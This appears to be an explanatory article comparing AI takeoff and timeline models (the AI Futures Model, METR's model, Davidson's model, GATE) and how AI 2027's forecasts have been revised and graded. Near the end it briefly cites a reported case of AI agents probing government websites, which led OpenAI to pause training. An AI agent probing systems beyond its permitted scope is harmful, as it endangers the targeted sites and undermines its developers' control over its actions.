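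The parameters are uncertain enough that the doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. In 17%, they speed up at least as much as in the old AI 2027 forecast, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 19 months at that ratio. They take 13 years if each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before.

Most of the difference from the old forecast comes from *m*, which the AI Futures Project estimated from historical data on how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other measures. This evidence is indirect, since AI might move through the range of human chess players or programmers much faster than through the range of human research judgement. Lifland told AXRP that the rate at which AI's taste improves is the most important parameter for a fast intelligence explosion, and that it "essentially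 hasn't been studied at all, publicly at least".

That has begun to change. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project described a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. In the preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research-taste tasks that have checkable answers. Partly because of this work, Lifland raised his estimates of how quickly taste improves and of how much better the best researcher is than the median one.

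The table shows approximately what these estimates and those of his colleagues would mean for the taste-only singularity. The last column uses the formula above, and assumes that Lifland's December result used a rate of 2.1 and that everyone shares his value of β. Brendan Halstead is a third author of the model's forecasts.

| Estimate | How quickly taste improves (the model's scale) | Best researcher's taste, compared with the median | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
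|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 20% longer |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 7% longer |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 11% shorter |

So three people who built and use the same model could disagree about whether taste alone would make progress accelerate, even though their estimates are fairly close. Better measurements of taste would therefore be very useful. The P-Zero tasks are a start, but checkable answers are easiest to write for small decisions, and the model requires an estimate of how well AI chooses whole research programmes.

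### Fast takeoffs without a singularity

A company can reach superintelligence quickly without a taste-only singularity because it keeps getting more chips. In Lifland's median case, research throughput has to rise by about 20% with each doubling to keep the next from taking longer. Under the throughput formula, that requires about a third more chips for experiments and AI coders. METR assumes compute will grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and at that rate a company gets a third more chips in less than four months. If the doublings take longer than that, the new chips are enough to keep them from slowing down.

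This is one reason the new model gives lower probabilities to both very fast and very slow takeoffs than the old forecast, which held compute fixed. Its simulations range from ones where superintelligence arrives a few months after SAR to ones where the intelligence explosion stalls until the company has more compute.

Takeoffs that start earlier tend to be faster. Of the simulations where a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35% have doublings that speed up more than in the old forecast, about twice the share for all simulations. This is because some parameters make automation more powerful both before and after the coder arrives, and because the authors assumed that AI that improves quickly at coding tends to improve quickly at taste. Kokotajlo isn't sure the pattern is right. If the coder arrives later, there will be far more chips by then, and the first methods that work will probably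 be wasteful, so AI researchers could find large efficiency gains quickly.

### Lifland's own forecast

Lifland's own forecast differs from the model's results. In December 2025 he raised the chance that superintelligence follows AC within a year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%.

His main reason is that the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. These effects take longer than software improvements, but he thinks they might make a substantial difference within a year. They matter most in the simulations without a taste-only singularity, where more hardware could still bring superintelligence within three years. He also expects a company with vast AI labour to move into research that needs less compute, and the production function doesn't allow for that move.

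Lifland thinks that correcting the model's unknown flaws would, on average, lengthen its predicted takeoff, but that the reasons to expect a faster takeoff are stronger. The model's median time from AC to superintelligence is around five years. Lifland told AXRP that his own median, which reflects his judgement of what the model leaves out, is two years, and that his 80th percentile is about ten.

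Kokotajlo likewise shifts some probability towards faster takeoffs. He calls the AI Futures Model the best model of the intelligence explosion, but trusts its forecast of takeoff length less than its forecast of when the AC will arrive. He also thinks that disputes about how to model takeoff matter more at this stage than better evidence about any one parameter.

One such change has already slowed the predicted takeoff. Until 2026, the model let a company use each software improvement immediately. It now simulates the leading AI model's training run, which adds the kind of retraining delay that Forethought had calculated. Halstead suspects there are other such delays that no one has thought of, because real research has many more steps than the model. He therefore gives a 25% chance that some unknown obstacle would stop AI from going from AC to top-expert level at every cognitive task in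 less than six months. But he also caps some of the slowest simulations at two, five or ten years, to allow for faster chip production.

### What METR's simpler model leaves out

METR's model from February 2026 has 8 parameters instead of 33. It took about 15 hours to build and write up, and it tests how much of the AI Futures Model's result depends on its more speculative parts. It has no time horizons and no separate quantity for research taste, and AI never automates the last fraction of the work. Software efficiency *S* improves according to

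d*S*/d*t* = [*L*/(1 − *f*)]^*a* × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1−β)

*L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is compute and *f* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. AI's tasks take no time in the model, so people can concentrate on the rest. If AI does half of the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people and the staff produces twice as much. If AI does 90%, the staff produces ten times as much. The corresponding figure for coding is 32 times in the AI Futures Model, which lets a surplus of one kind of work make up slightly for a shortage of another.

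The exponents *a* and ζ determine how much difference this makes. In the middle of METR's ranges, *a* is about 0.21 and ζ about 0.69. Raising automation from 90% to 99% gives people ten times as much effective labour, but makes research only 1.6 times faster. Ten times the compute makes it almost five times faster. METR finds that compute growth contributes more to research than the extra labour from automation does.

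The share of automated tasks rises with effective compute:

*f* = 1 / [1 + (*E*/(*C* × *S*))^*v*]

Here *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half of AI research, and *v* is how quickly automation rises as AI improves. With *v* in the middle of METR's range, going from 50% to 99% automation takes about 490,000 times as much effective compute. METR assumes that software currently improves fivefold a year and compute grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. At that pace, going from 50% to 99% would take about five years. If AI did only a quarter of the work in January 2026, the bottom of METR's range, reaching 99% from there would take a little over six years.

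The full simulations also let compute growth slow after 2029 and let the pace of software progress change. Their median date for 99% automation is mid-2032 in one part of the note and late 2032 in another. By 2035, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher, and in most simulations software is 1,000 to 10 million times more efficient.

Even so, software grows more slowly than an exponential. Suppose it has become 100,000 times more efficient. With β at 0.65, the middle of METR's range, each further percentage gain takes about 1,800 times as much research as it did at the start. With 1,000 times as much research, software would then improve at a little over half its original rate. AI progress could transform the world without a software explosion if compute kept growing and AI took over nearly all of the work.

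METR overstates its case when it concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it down. Its simulations are fairly robust to changing one parameter at a time, and even a β of 0.9 delays 99% automation only to about 2034. But the parameters are educated guesses, partly taken from other models, so agreement with those models isn't independent evidence. METR also doubts that anyone could test the model on earlier data, because AI did so little AI research before 2025.

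METR's equation sets no limit on how much extra labour or compute can speed up research, so it predicts faster progress than the AI Futures Model. Lifland considers this implausible, because it implies that the same number of people could make unlimited progress if they had unlimited compute. METR replies that developers with unlimited compute might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, and that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period it models. If labour and compute have equal weights and compute stays the same, 100 times the effective labour makes research 10 times faster without a ceiling, and 6.7 times faster with the ceiling implied by a ρ of −0.155. The disagreement therefore matters somewhat before full automation, but much more in a takeoff with thousands of times as much labour.

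METR doesn't present this as a takeoff model. The forecast ends roughly where the AI Futures Model's third stage begins, so it can't rule out a fast takeoff. If superhuman taste made research many times more efficient, progress after 2032 could be much faster than the equation predicts.

### Adding the rest of the economy

The AI Futures Model and METR's model both use fixed forecasts for the growth of compute and human staff, so they leave out the possibility that companies would buy more chips if AI became extremely profitable. Davidson's full takeoff model and Epoch AI's GATE include this kind of response, but represent AI research more simply.

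Davidson estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. His median was three years. He estimated that this requires about 10,000 times as much effective compute, an increase that would take four years if growth stayed at the recent rate of about tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers run the simulations with their own settings.

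Davidson's model also automates hardware research, so chips can become more efficient during the takeoff. It holds fixed the amount of effective compute that full automation requires, which comes from comparisons with the human brain. Neither this model nor *GATE* has a scale for taste like the AI Futures Model's. In both, an AI either can or can't do a research task, and how well it chooses experiments makes no separate difference. The three-year result also covers a different stretch of progress, from well before an AC to the point when AI can do every cognitive task, which is short of superintelligence.

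*GATE* focuses more on investment. Spending on compute lets developers train and run better AI, which automates more work and raises output, so the economy can invest more. *GATE* also includes research on chips and software, and makes it costly to expand computing capacity or other capital quickly. Optional additions account for investors' uncertainty, workers who can't easily change jobs, and the benefits that one company's research brings to others. According to the AI Futures Project, *GATE*'s median settings produce AI in 2034 that can do almost everything a person can.

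Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* explains that the large economic gains in the GATE model arrive over roughly a decade. Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the assumptions are unrealistic. In the model, AI can replace human labour at every task without robots or other equipment, which makes growth too fast, while technology outside AI never improves, which makes growth too slow. With the default settings, the world immediately invests 20% of its output in AI. Actual investment in AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year, or about 1% of world output.

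Greenblatt reviewed *GATE* and found that even its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than the takeoff he considers most likely. He couldn't tell which parameters made its results differ from those of earlier models. One plausible cause is its treatment of research, because *GATE* focuses on how automation spreads through the economy, while Greenblatt expects large gains from better and faster AI researchers.

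The AI Futures Project notes that both economic models continue past the full automation of AI research, but that their creators don't claim they describe that period well. The models are better suited to estimating how investment would respond to AI than to predicting the months after a SAR. The AI Futures Model is better suited to those months than to estimating the investment response, so Lifland adjusts its results for the effects of hardware and the wider economy. No published model combines a detailed account of research taste with an economy that responds to AI.

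| Model | Main inputs | Treatment of parallel work | Limit from compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Coding labour, experiment compute and research taste; forecasts for chips and staff | *n* times the coding labour counts as √*n* | Caps the gain from coding, but better taste can raise research effort further | AC to superintelligence: 26% chance within one year, 43% within three, with Lifland's settings |
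| METR's simpler model | Human labour, share of tasks automated and compute; forecasts for chips and staff | An exponent of about 0.2 on labour, including the gain from automation | No fixed ceiling, but compute matters more than labour | 99% automation of AI research around 2032; software grows more slowly than an exponential |
| Davidson's full takeoff model | Share of tasks automated, compute, and research on software and hardware | Diminishing returns to research as a whole | Experiments need compute, but hardware research can improve chips | Median of three years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
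| *GATE* | Investment, compute, automation, and research on software and hardware | Diminishing returns to research as a whole | The economy has to pay for computing capacity, and rapid expansion costs more | AI that can do almost everything a person can in 2034; economic gains over about a decade |

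## How have the forecasts fared so far?

AI progress has so far been somewhat slower than AI 2027 predicted. In 2025, its forecasters delayed their predicted dates for automated coding by several years, and in 2026 they reversed part of that delay. These changes are weak evidence about their takeoff forecasts, because no company has yet built the AI that would start a takeoff.

*AI 2027* was never a confident prediction that its scenario would happen in 2027. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, but by publication in April 2025 that median had moved to 2028. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) objects that newspapers compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median of the new one, which made the change look bigger. The table shows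 the forecasters' medians for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row is approximate because it subtracts the shift of about 1.5 years that they reported in April 2026.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
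| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland had both revised their forecasts by much more before. Kokotajlo's median moved from roughly 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 by that November, and Lifland's was 2060 in 2021.

### Objections to the 2025 timelines model

AI 2027 starts its takeoff in March 2027 and supports that date with a separate timelines model. The most detailed criticism of that model is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by titotal, a computational physicist. It objects most strongly to how the model extrapolates METR's time horizons. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, an endless series of doublings takes 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. Even a horizon that starts at a nanosecond therefore becomes infinite before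 the end of 2029.

METR's data couldn't justify this choice of curve. titotal fitted two curves to the data, each with three adjustable parameters, and they matched it almost equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon and the other reached a time horizon of a few months.

titotal also ran the model's formula for AI's effect on research backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, but Nikola Jurkovic, one of the forecasters, had estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. In the version of the model that the authors preferred, the write-up fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, yet the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen by hand.

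Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, and agreed that a graph they had shared didn't represent the model's typical results. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. Lifland conceded that the exact curve was fairly arbitrary, but argued that an AI would probably find it easier to go from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks than from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. He also accepted that the model's many free parameters were a reason to distrust the forecast.

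They replied more generally that nobody could test every part of such a model against data without leaving out important factors, and that theirs was still the best available. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* partly agrees with them, arguing that titotal sometimes goes too far in demanding a close match with past data. I think this is a reasonable defence of publishing the model, but the best available model can still be too weak to support forecasting a particular year.

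FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the timelines forecast, predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. Its median was 2032, and theirs were 2027 and 2028. Lifland pointed out that the forecast displayed all three estimates prominently, so readers could see how much the dates depended on the choice of parameters.

### What the December 2025 model corrected

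The AI Futures Model moved the forecast close to FutureSearch's date. With Lifland's median settings, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one predicted December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down this five-year shift roughly as follows.

| Change | Added delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Less speed-up from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
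| Slower growth in compute and research staff | 1 year |
| Counting compute for experiments as an input to research | 1 year |

If the old model uses a time horizon that doubles at a steady rate, it predicts September 2028, so the difference is only 3.25 years.

The largest correction fixed two errors in the old model. The model had left out diminishing returns, so an AI that permanently doubled research effort would have doubled the growth rate of software efficiency forever. It also overestimated how much AI partway to a superhuman coder would contribute. About half of that second error came from a bug, and the rest from an optimistic choice of formula. titotal had found a problem in the same part of the model six months earlier, using a backward calculation.

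Only about 0.6 years of the five-year shift came from time horizons growing more slowly than the forecasters had expected. The rest came mainly from changes to the model and its assumptions. The forecast could easily move by several years again, in either direction, without much new evidence.

The new model also forecasts a slower takeoff. It gives a 38% chance that going from a superhuman coder to superintelligence would be at least as fast as the old model's median.

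### Earlier dates in 2026

The next revisions were based more on events. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had published an improved set of tasks, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the fast trend in time horizons. Both forecasters had previously assumed a doubling time of 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo shortened to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

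Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This was a change of judgement, and METR's measurements could not show which threshold was right. Coding agents were also selling well, with Claude Code's annualised revenue passing $2.5 billion in early February, nine months after its release.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They said they felt somewhat more confident, partly because their three methods of estimating when the automated coder will arrive agreed. The method based on coding uplift partly answers titotal's criticism, because its results depend much less on whether growth is faster than exponential, but uplift is hard to measure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead tried not to look at the results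 while choosing their parameters, but Lifland had already seen the results of a simplified uplift model.

Halstead thought the model was overconfident, so he lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

The forecasters' views haven't converged as evidence has come in. When a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were still about as far apart as before, Lifland agreed this was "somewhat concerning". In the same discussion, one of the forecasters said that OpenAI's Astra hadn't influenced the forecasts, because the model already predicts a series of increasingly powerful systems. By early October, the AI Futures Project had not published a newer update.

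### Grading AI 2027 against events

AI 2027 described events month by month, so Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, could compare it with what happened. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) calculated how fast each measure had moved compared with the scenario, and put overall progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace.

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
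| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation for the leading company | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% depends on how they combined the results. They averaged within categories first, which gave totals between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gave 75%, but seven were about compute, and they didn't want compute to count for nearly half of the total. The result for time horizons depended on which version of the old forecast they used. Progress was at 104% of the pace of a typical simulation that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 66% of the pace on the graph they first published, which contained an error.

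In August they raised their overall estimate to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, because they had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Some of the scenario's events for mid-2026 hadn't happened, such as China consolidating its AI projects.

All of these comparisons cover the period before automated coding. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if everything continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, they estimated that it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. But progress in 2025 came mostly from human researchers and more chips, whereas the length of a takeoff depends on how much research AI systems could do without people. A company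 could therefore have a fast takeoff or stall after automated coding, whether it reached that point late or on time.

The most relevant measure is how much AI speeds up research, on which progress was well behind the scenario. The AI Futures Project explained that its starting estimate had been too high because METR hadn't yet published its trial of experienced developers. Its revised estimate for late 2025 was close to its original estimate for early 2025. In a comment on Second Thoughts, one of the graders said the low score mostly reflected this correction to the starting estimate, not slow growth since then. The correction is still a reason for caution about the much larger speed-ups in the takeoff forecast, which also came largely from judgement.

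Better measurements may not settle the question of takeoff speeds soon. In December 2025, Kokotajlo expected little evidence about them over the following year, and he thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about the value of any parameter.

### What other forecasters expect

Large panels of forecasters generally expect a longer wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

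That is at least 13 years later than Lifland's median in April 2026. The definitions differ, but the AI Futures Project's milestone is also demanding, so the definitions probably don't explain the whole gap. Some of it may be because the AI Futures forecasts now exclude the possibility of deliberate slowdowns.

Surveys can be very sensitive to wording. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for fully automating every occupation. People who follow AI closely also disagree. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave about a 6% chance that Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 would come true.

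Short-term results don't show that one group of forecasters is consistently more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, forecasters as a group expected more progress in 2025 than occurred, and those who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make more aggressive benchmark predictions. But in a survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite, forecasters underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Forecasters who agree about future benchmark scores can still disagree about timelines, because they differ on how well those scores reflect AI's ability to do real work.

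### When companies slow down

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project hadn't made clear whether its forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns. Its supplementary material implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had assumed they didn't. The August update made every forecast conditional on AI progress going "as fast as is technically feasible".

Companies were already departing from that condition. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, and the company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI also paused training of its latest models, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government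 Sites...* (2026). The company said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

These pauses make a forecast that assumes no pauses a poorer guide to actual dates, though they don't refute it. A two-week pause by itself would hardly change a year-long takeoff. An open-ended pause could matter much more, especially if it also stopped a company from using its best AI systems for research, because the company would then lose the extra labour that was supposed to make the takeoff fast.

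The effect would also depend on what other companies did. If the leaders are at most two months apart, as Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated, a company that paused for longer than that could lose its lead while the field slowed only a little. A coordinated slowdown would have a larger effect. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research and requiring more transparency from AI companies. The project's model can now estimate how limits on compute for AI development would change the pace of progress, but its headline forecasts assume no such limits.
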